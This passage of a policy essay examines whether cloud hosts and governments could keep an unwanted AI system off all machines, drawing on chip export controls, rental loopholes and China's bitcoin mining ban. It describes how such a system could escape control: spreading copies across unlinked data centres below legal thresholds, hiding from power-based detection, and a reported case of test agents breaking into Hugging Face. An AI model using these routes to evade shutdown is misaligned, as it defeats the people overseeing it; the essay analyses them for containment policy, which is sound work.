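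Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the US government has a legal claim over about three quarters of the total. This figure is only a rough guide because it mixes capacity with investment and includes unbuilt data centres.

A legal claim is also weaker than control. Both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data stored abroad, but an order to hand over data is different from an order to cut off a customer. An American-run data centre in Jakarta has to satisfy two governments. This usually makes refusal more likely, since either government can object to a customer, but Indonesia could also forbid the company from cutting off a customer the US government objects to.

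### What hosts and governments stand to gain

One dubious customer is worth almost nothing to a hyperscaler. An H100 rented for about $2.65 an hour on one-year terms in May 2026, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. At that price, the sixteen chips that run one copy of a trillion-weight model bring in about $1,000 a day, while Amazon's cloud business takes in about $500 million. If Amazon noticed such a customer, it would be foolish to risk a contract with a bank or a government for that income. But a neocloud with ten eight-chip servers would get a fifth of its income from the same customer.

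Debt adds to the pressure on smaller firms. Sean (2026), in *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power*, calculates that interest payments at CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, were four times its operating income in the third quarter of 2026. But CoreWeave has more orders than it can fill. Its creditors want it to finish its data centres, and it gains nothing by seeking customers whom other providers refuse.

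A host with idle chips would be more tempted, but few hosts have idle chips in 2026. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September that the supply of AI chips for rent had "gone to zero", and H100 rents had risen 36% in the year to May. During a shortage, hosts can choose their customers. If demand fell, chips would sit idle while hosts still owed interest, so I expect refusal to be least reliable in a slump.

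Large companies are affected too. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report that Oracle, Meta and Google have also begun to borrow for their data centres.

Neoclouds do have one strong reason to behave well, since their tenants include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. When some providers ignored or disputed security flaws that SemiAnalysis had reported to them, it told their customers and investors, which it says worked every time. Similarly, players in the experiment by Riedl and colleagues raised their effort after others excluded them. But the security flaws endangered the tenants, who may care much less about what another tenant is running.

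Governments have mixed motives too. Many want their own AI computing so that they depend less on the United States, and some now insist on full operational control or majority local ownership of clouds, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. Deloitte predicts that the share of AI computing managed outside American and Chinese companies will rise from 10% to 20% by 2030. This independence makes unanimous refusal harder, because providers would answer to dozens of home governments instead of two. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Stanford HAI finds that the "sovereign" products of American companies often rearrange a country's dependence without removing it.

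Hyperscalers also depend on their own government's help, so they will readily drop a customer it dislikes but will find it much harder to refuse the government itself. *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) describes an alliance in which the American state helps cloud companies build data centres and uses export controls against their foreign competitors.

### What the law allows and requires

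In most cases, American law allows hosts to refuse a workload but does not require them to. A host may turn away almost any customer if it keeps to its contracts and does not discriminate on grounds such as race. After Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, a federal judge declined to order it to resume. Sanctions and export controls bar hosts from serving some customers, but the law has largely let hosts decide how closely to check the rest. Several proposals would change that. Hosts generally have to decide separately whether to refuse a customer, because an agreement among competitors to shut one out can violate antitrust law.

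Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't remove it promptly, but governments may not require it to monitor everything its customers store. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but its duties fall mainly on those who develop, sell or use the systems, so a company that only rents out the machines has few obligations under it. The Data Act, in force for cloud services since September 2025, requires providers to help customers switch to a competitor. This rule was meant to stop cloud companies from locking customers in, but it also makes it slightly easier for a customer refused by one provider to move to another.

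Chinese hosts have the least discretion. They must verify customers' identities, block forbidden content and report it to the authorities, and AI services that could influence public opinion must register with the state. The government could order all Chinese hosts at once to refuse to host an AI. But the existing rules mainly cover what the public can see, so a workload that publishes nothing may attract less attention.

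Gulf governments can also order hosts to act. The United Arab Emirates' 2021 cybercrime law, for example, punishes people who ignore an official order to remove illegal content. Saudi Arabia has considered giving up some of this authority to attract foreign customers. Its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would let foreign law apply in certain data centres in the country. Those foreign rules could be strict or lax, depending on which countries Saudi Arabia made agreements with.

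### Will some countries specialise in permissiveness?

The security scholar Brian Nussbaum expects AI to develop as offshore finance did. In his Lawfare essay *Offshore* (2023), he imagines a firm that wants to sell AI-written misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, a sale its own country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each step may be legal where it happens, and no single regulator sees the whole operation.

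Nussbaum also points to shipping, where many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter safety, labour and tax rules, and those countries profit from the business. Nussbaum argues that if owners can do this with huge, easily tracked ships, controlling digital assets should be even harder.

But a shipowner can change flags without moving the ship, whereas a data centre has to be in the permissive country, which must supply the land and power and obtain the chips. Tan and Thelen think this has changed how technology companies behave. Older internet platforms owned little and could move operations wherever the rules suited them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent more than $200 billion on data centres in 2024. They can't move the buildings, so they try to get along with the governments that control the sites.

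This is good evidence about the owners of data centres but not about their customers, who can move easily. A terabyte of weights takes little more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The immobility of data centres therefore limits how big a haven can get, but has much less effect on whether one exists. At $2.65 per chip-hour, a host would need to charge about $370,000 a year to run one copy of a trillion-weight model, which plenty of criminals could pay. For 10,000 copies, the price would be about $3.7 billion a year, which few customers except governments and very large companies could afford. The host would also need 160,000 chips, in buildings that other governments could easily find.

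Nussbaum conceded in 2023 that the best AI systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but expected models to become smaller and spread to less careful owners. Developers have since published capable models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, so a customer no longer needs a licence from a firm in Ireland. The chain of companies would still help hide the customer's identity. If the shell company looked respectable, a strict host could accept the workload by mistake, so the customer might not need a permissive country.

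### Weak isolation between customers

A host can also end up running a workload it never accepted. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 AI cloud providers and found serious weaknesses in the barriers meant to separate customers. At some providers, one customer could have seen another's data. In the worst case, a customer could have run programs on another's machines. The exposed information belonged to banks, universities and AI laboratories, among others, and in one case to a national intelligence agency.

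Most of the weaknesses came from outdated software or incorrect settings. The providers fixed them, and SemiAnalysis either checked the repairs or received written confirmation. The tests covered only companies that supplied a cluster for review, so the results don't show how common such problems are among the other providers on its list.

Two days after SemiAnalysis published these findings, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned that the next AI agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though they were searching for information about a test, not for computing power. Hugging Face contained the attack four days after it began, but a company willing to host the agents would have had no reason to contain them.

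## Renting restricted AI chips across borders

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the restriction to Chinese companies' branches abroad. It wants to keep one group of customers from using these chips in any country, which makes this the closest existing case to keeping an AI system off every machine. But until November 2026 the rules barely restricted renting the chips.

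### Why renting was legal

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export of American technology, its re-export between foreign countries, and its transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in the data centre, and the company only sends instructions and receives results. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that data centres could therefore generally serve customers who would have needed a licence to import the same chip.

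BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Cloud companies built their compliance systems around that position.

One agency therefore decided whether a Chinese company could buy a restricted chip, while every company that owned such chips decided for itself whether to rent them out. Preventing all rentals would have required several hundred companies to refuse.

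Rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, as Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS. A chip maker has little say over who uses a chip after selling it, or for what. A cloud company can check a customer's identity, see how much computing the customer uses, and cut off access at any time. Heim and Egan recommended identity checks for large customers and a ban only for companies already on a US blacklist. They feared that a blanket ban would send customers to less regulated countries and give China another reason to develop its own chips.

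But these advantages belong to the data centre's operator. If the operator is an Indonesian telecoms company, the US government has to persuade or compel it to use them.

### Four attempts to close the gap

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose customer checks for American cloud companies. The department's January 2024 proposal would have made these companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The order initially defined such models as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

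President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department has not finalized the rule. Even a final rule would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own machines.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit how many chips each country could have. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. In the earlier model, the rule would have limited $K$, the room available at willing hosts, without requiring every host to refuse.

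Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026.

That announcement accidentally opened another gap. The Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign branches to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). About a year later, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips exporters shipped in the meantime. The guidance let data centres keep using those chips. One regulator's ambiguity had affected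 sellers everywhere at once, much like the permissive law in the ten-country example.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly. Its Senate sponsors argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such access, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, where this one was still pending in mid-November.

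Passing the bill would not by itself forbid any rental. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and countries are covered. The research group IAPS also says in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

The proposed Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Congressman Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). American law generally forbids providers to give the government customers' content or records voluntarily, so a provider that suspects a Chinese military contractor of renting its chips currently takes a legal risk by reporting it.

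The sponsors describe the reporting as voluntary, but the bill's text would also require know-your-customer checks, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). These checks would matter more than permission to report, because a provider that doesn't check who its customers are has little to report. Congress's records list the bill as H.R. 9546, introduced in the House on June 30, 2026.

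Meanwhile, the US government also loosened its rules on direct sales. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications to sell the H200, a more capable version of the H100, to customers in China case by case instead of presuming refusal. President Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

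### Who rented what, and who knew

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur that March with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 4.8 petabytes of training data, which would take more than a year to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Their company had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre, or roughly 2,400 Nvidia chips at eight per server.

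The company had first signed the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. When scrutiny increased there, the data centre asked it to register a Malaysian company instead, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The data centre knew who its customer was and helped make the customer harder for others to identify.

Another Wall Street Journal investigation, published in November 2025, traced a larger deal in Indonesia. The telecoms company Indosat bought 32 server racks containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for about $100 million. The seller was Aivres, an American server company part-owned by Inspur, a Chinese firm on the US blacklist. Aivres also helped to arrange the rental to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, so both Aivres and Indosat knew who would use the computing power.

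The Japanese case was larger still. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, had secured much of the computing power from about 15,000 Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, a former marketing-data company. The contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion and went through a third party. Japan is a close American ally, and even the Diffusion Rule would have exempted it from the cap on chips.

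Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and rented the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 46,000 chips.

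These hosts knowingly accepted their customers. Indosat knew who it was serving, and Megaspeed built its business on customers of this kind. As far as anyone had told them, they were acting within the law. In its November 2026 rule, BIS made claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "significant but contestable".

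### The November 2026 rule

BIS reached many of these hosts without waiting for the Senate. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS still does not treat renting in itself as an export. The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

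The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold in H100s is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

This limit applies to all restricted customers of one data centre together, or of several data centres linked to share work. It is far below what companies use to train a leading model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the limit is meant to prevent such training. But at sixteen chips per copy, 760 H100s can run 47 copies of a trillion-weight model. The copies do not need to exchange data, so a customer could spread 4,700 copies over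 a hundred unlinked data centres and stay under the limit at each.

The rule is also meant to cover chips that are already installed. A host that wants to switch its chips to serving restricted customers above the threshold now needs a licence, even if the original sale was legal. Hosts that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain one, or they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a host that wants to expand, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

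The rules are stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Exporters need a licence to send any advanced chips there, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip purchases. These threats give governments that want data centres a reason to police them, which the 2009 policy did not.

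Japan is not on the list of five. Outside those five countries and the ones to which exports already needed licences, the rule depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. BIS requires exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns a customer, but a willing host can make that difficult, as the Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent shows.

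Disagreement inside the US government helped delay the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed, but that Commerce had stood in the way. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the rule themselves, which Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called unprecedented. A single state may contain several gatekeepers, and for months the most reluctant one set US policy.

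### What the chip sellers did

In early November, before the rule came out, Nvidia told cloud companies that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they would supply no chips if *any* of the capacity went to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC.

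As a result, thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, went up for sale within a week. Many had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres began seeking American buyers, and B300 rents fell by about 7% in a month. Nvidia's sellers, unlike the network carrier in the earlier calculation, don't need to detect anything, because they can ask hosts for a promise before shipping the chips and refuse further orders if a host breaks it.

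The sellers' condition is also stricter than the law. A Chinese hospital that wants to rent twenty chips is far below the legal threshold, but a neocloud that rents to it could lose its chip supply. Sellers probably find a total ban easier to defend than an estimate of each host's Chinese business.

In mid-November, before the restrictions arrived, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new limits, according to three people cited in the Reuters report *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026). Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, had already looked at data centres in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It mainly wanted chips to run its models but also asked about training. If European hosts had agreed, the five-country list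 would not have covered them.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies can also obtain chips illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered news reports, online advertisements and traders' claims.

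Prosecutors have dealt with only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At about $30,000 per chip, $160 million is roughly 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the central estimate for one year.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also alleged that the conspirators set up dummy servers for inspectors to find, in which case counting the servers in a data centre would not be enough to verify where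 the chips are.

Access to rented chips is easier to cut off later than access to smuggled ones. A Japanese company that rents out a chip in Osaka still controls it and can cut off the customer if Japan's government or Nvidia insists, whereas a chip smuggled into Shenzhen is out of American reach for as long as it works.

### How much got through

BIS did not say how much computing Chinese companies had rented (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026), so any total is a rough estimate. The table converts the cases above into H100-equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. The Megaspeed figure is based on an assumed $2 billion spent on Blackwell chips at Indosat's price.

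| Route | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian data centre | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| Tencent through Datasection | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| Megaspeed, for $2 billion | 46,000 | 115,000 |
| Smuggling in 2024, central estimate | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Total | about 206,000 | about 300,000 |

Estimating how much the controls withheld requires a guess at what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI put all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and a fifth of that is 4 million. The leaks in the table total about 7.5% of those 4 million.

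The true share is certainly higher, because the table leaves out smuggling in 2025 and every rental that journalists did not uncover. If it includes only a fifth of the total, 1.5 million H100-equivalents got past the controls, or 38% of the 4 million. Chinese companies also legally bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them, and Huawei supplied others. These purchases reduce how much computing the controls withheld, but they are not failures of refusal, because the US government either allowed them or had no control over them.

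Prices also suggest that the controls restrict Chinese companies' access to chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market in November 2026, and describes both renting abroad and buying permitted chips as dwindling options. Later that month, rents for B300s outside China were falling. If Chinese companies could easily have rented all the chips they needed abroad, they would have had little reason to pay black-market prices, and their demand would have kept rents up.

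The case that the controls mainly moved demand abroad is strongest for the years before November 2026. Tencent found Blackwell chips in Japan, and Megaspeed built a large company on the difference between selling chips and renting them out. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS began to map the legal rental market only in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for looser controls. He said that American companies competing abroad would help to hold back Chinese rivals. Nvidia had an obvious interest in looser controls, but Heim and Egan, who did not sell chips, had also warned that a blanket ban would encourage China to develop its own chips.

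Both views can be right, because demand can move abroad and still exceed the capacity available there. The controls probably deprived China's largest developers of a good deal of computing power, since a company that needs a hundred thousand chips has few places to rent them and is hard to hide. They did much less to stop a customer who needs sixteen chips, and the November rule allows a data centre to rent that many to a Chinese company without a licence.

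## China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle. Whoever solves it adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared record and earns new bitcoins. Most miners join a *mining pool*, which combines its members' guesses and splits the rewards. A pool can estimate where its members are because their internet addresses usually reveal the country.

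In mid-2021 China ordered a stop to bitcoin mining within its borders, which then made up almost half of the world's total. The ban covered a whole kind of computing, whoever the customer was, whereas the American chip controls keep one group of customers away from hardware that others may use freely. China could also order power companies to enforce the ban.

### Measuring where the miners are

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, mapped bitcoin mining from September 2019 to January 2022, as its *Methodology* explains. Three or four mining pools added up their members' computing power by country and sent the centre only the totals. These pools did 32% to 38% of the world's mining, and the centre assumed that the remaining miners had the same geographic spread.

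A miner can distort the map by connecting through a proxy, a server elsewhere that passes the traffic on. In August 2021 the map put 9% of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland, where the centre knew of no meaningful mining. Using a proxy costs money, because it delays a miner's messages and a solution that arrives late may earn nothing. Miners normally have no reason to accept that cost, so the map is probably less reliable just after a ban than in quiet times.

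Proxies don't affect estimates of the network's total computing power, because analysts work it out from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. This power is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

### One ban, many enforcers

China's share of global bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Chinese miners were also used to moving. Many used coal power in Xinjiang during the dry season and took their machines to Sichuan in the rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 rainy season to 61.1% at its peak.

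Fortune (2021) reported that China's central government had discouraged mining for years, but authorities in some remote areas welcomed it for the revenue. On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. The South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies* reports that the cabinet had never targeted mining before, and that its motives were financial stability and lower carbon emissions. Three days later, *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown* (Lau, 2021) described mining companies withdrawing from the country.

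Provincial governments did most of the enforcement. Inner Mongolia, with about 8% of the world's mining, set up a platform where the public could report miners, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). On June 18 Sichuan issued a notice giving the state grid company two days to shut down 26 suspected mining firms. The South China Morning Post, which saw a copy of the notice, reported that electricity suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report back by June 25.

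The 26 firms were easy to find because they had registered with the government and tried to work with it. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* predicted that the order would be less effective against smaller miners, who bought electricity privately from small power plants outside the state grid. Beijing's decision still needed the cooperation of many lesser gatekeepers, some of which had been making money from mining.

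Beijing gave local governments incentives to cooperate. A national notice in September 2021 banned new mining projects and made enforcement of that ban part of the state's energy-saving ratings for local governments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)* reported that the government also planned new data centres to compensate provinces for lost mining revenue.

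Some mining projects, however, posed as cloud computing businesses to escape supervision, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In June 2022 Shanghai's economic and development commissions told every data-centre operator in the city to check whether its users were mining, stop any who were, and sign a pledge not to take part. An operator that broke the pledge could face higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record. This duty resembles the know-your-customer duty that American proposals would place on AI hosts, but it requires operators to check what customers run rather than who they are.

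### From zero back to a fifth

The network's total computing power fell by 38% in June 2021. This was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, so Rauchs (2021) inferred in *Geographic shift* that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. The Cambridge map showed practically no mining in China in July or August.

In September the map suddenly showed 30.5 EH/s in China, or 22% of the world total. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), miners are unlikely to have found or built so many hidden sites in one month. More probably, many had kept running behind foreign proxies, then switched to Chinese proxies, which cause less delay, once they felt confident enough.

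The centre's own figures give a rough minimum for how much Chinese mining its August figure of zero missed. They imply that the world total rose from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September. Even if machines in China accounted for that whole rise of 16 EH/s, the other 14.5 EH/s that appeared there in September must already have been running in August, when the map placed it in other countries. That is 12% of the August total. The estimate assumes that the pools' members are typical and that few machines came back from abroad.

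By January 2022 China had 21.1% of the network's hash rate, or about 40 EH/s. Before the ban the network had reached roughly 194 EH/s, and China's 46% share of that was about 89 EH/s. So about half of China's mining had survived or restarted seven months after the government, which has unusual control over its power companies, ordered it to stop.

### Where the rest went

Miners in other countries replaced the lost computing power within six months. The network's total computing power hit its low of 57.5 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27, 2021, though single-day figures vary widely. By December 21 it had almost regained its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

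Bitcoin's own rules sped this up by making it more profitable to host machines elsewhere as China switched its machines off. The network pays a fixed number of new bitcoins for each solved puzzle, and it adjusts the difficulty so that miners solve one about every ten minutes. Once the difficulty had adjusted to the 38% drop, the remaining 62% of the computing power shared the same payout, so each machine still running earned about 1.6 times as many new bitcoins as before.

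The table shows shares of the world's mining. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from the Cambridge map, and the 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0% | about 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
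| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Part of the jump between April and August came from the way shares are calculated, since every other country's share rises when China's disappears. But American mining also grew in absolute terms, from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Not all of that growth came from Chinese miners, because American mining had already been growing faster than the network before the crackdown.

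The 2026 figures are estimates from Luxor, a company that employs Philpot and sells hardware, software and financial services to miners. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has not updated its map since January 2022. It surveyed 49 mining companies in 2024 instead, and its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) puts 75.4% of their activity in the United States. But American companies were much more willing to answer, and the survey collected no data on mining in China.

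If Luxor's estimate is about right, China is still the third-largest mining country five years after the ban, with 115 EH/s. The authorities are still trying to enforce the ban. ForkLog reports that analysts linked a decline from 125 to 120 EH/s in early 2026 to raids in Xinjiang the previous December.

### The receiving countries start to refuse

Kazakhstan had cheap power and a border with China, and its mining peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Electricity then ran short, and repeated outages at the end of the year forced miners to suspend work, as did a week-long internet shutdown during unrest in January 2022. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners, and by January the country's mining had slipped to 25 EH/s.

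Kazakhstan later rationed miners' electricity and made them sell coins through the Astana International Financial Centre. By June 2026 the country had about 15 EH/s of hashrate, in a network several times larger than in 2021, and had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. Philpot notes that the government has signed a decree giving the industry tax exemptions, so Kazakhstan may be about to become a willing host again.

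Other countries tightened their rules too. Russia has banned mining in some regions, Ethiopia froze new permits in mid-2025, and Norway began opposing new mining sites the same year. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban in May 2026, yet its mining grew by about 20% between March and June. Philpot quotes an analyst who says the state does most of the mining itself and enforces the ban against private miners who draw on the household grid.

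These governments mostly acted to protect their electricity supply, each when its own grid came under strain. Even a willing host can run out of spare power, and this drove miners out of Kazakhstan. But because the refusals came years apart, displaced miners could always find another country with power to spare, such as Paraguay, which had 4.7% of the world's mining by June 2026. The network shrank by about 12% in the first half of 2026, after the price of bitcoin had halved, and Philpot attributes this to lost profits, not regulation. By late October it was back near 1,100 EH/s, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026).

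Whether the ban failed depends on what China wanted. It wanted to save electricity at home and to keep its citizens away from a speculative currency, and halving domestic mining helped considerably with the first aim. The ban did much less for the climate. Research by Alex de Vries and colleagues, cited by the Cambridge centre, suggests that it worsened bitcoin's carbon footprint because miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower.

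China also let its mining-machine manufacturers keep exporting, although the whole industry depended on them. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, three manufacturers, all founded in China, had made over 99% of the mining machines in use. An export ban would not have affected machines already abroad, but it would have slowed the recovery. The United States now applies this kind of pressure through the companies that sell Nvidia's chips.

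### How far this applies to AI

An unwanted AI system shares the features that let bitcoin mining continue despite the ban. Its operator can pay, it can run in almost any country, and some hosts will want the income. In some places, those hosts are bitcoin mining companies. Philpot counts more than $70 billion in AI and other high-performance computing contracts that publicly traded mining companies have announced, often for sites they built for mining.

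AI hardware is very different from mining hardware, though. A mining machine works alone and exchanges little data with its pool, so a miner can load a few dozen onto a truck and plug them in beside a remote dam. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) points out that large AI clusters need fast connections between their chips, cost far more relative to the electricity they use, and serve customers who expect them to stay on. These clusters are fewer and larger than mining sites and can't move with the rainy season. A ban enforced through power companies would probably remove large AI clusters more thoroughly than the 2021 ban removed mining, and the replacements abroad would take longer to build.

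The comparison is much less encouraging for a small workload. An AI customer can copy a file to a host that already has machines instead of shipping any. The machines are also not hard to hide. The companies in Cambridge's 2024 survey used 7.3 gigawatts to produce 268 EH/s. At that rate, China's remaining 115 EH/s draws about 3 gigawatts, or somewhat less if the machines have improved. The two servers that run one copy of a trillion-weight model draw about 20 kilowatts. If China cannot find gigawatts of forbidden mining, no government is likely to find one such copy from its electricity use. The supply of chips would limit hidden AI, because mining machines can't run it.

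Inspectors would also find it harder to identify a violation involving AI once inside the building. Modern mining machines contain chips that can only mine, so an inspector who finds a warehouse full of them has found a violation. But the chips that run an unwanted AI system can also run hospital software and customer-service chatbots. A government that wants to stop only one system therefore has to find out what each customer is running, as Shanghai asked its data centres to do.

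## Companies that refused by choice: Kiwi Farms, Israel's Unit 8200 and the Pentagon

American hosts that refused an AI system would usually do so by choice, whereas China's power companies cut off bitcoin miners because the government told them to. In recent years companies have chosen to refuse a harassment forum, a foreign intelligence unit and the US military.

### Kiwi Farms

Members of the internet forum Kiwi Farms harass individuals, often transgender or autistic people. In August 2022 one member sent Canadian police a false report that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She responded by campaigning on Twitter for technology companies to stop serving the forum.

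The campaign concentrated on Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. Cloudflare did not store the forum's pages, but a site with so many opponents struggles to stay online without protection. The company first argued that it should act on court orders rather than public opinion. On September 3, twelve days into the campaign, it dropped the forum anyway, citing an immediate threat to human life.

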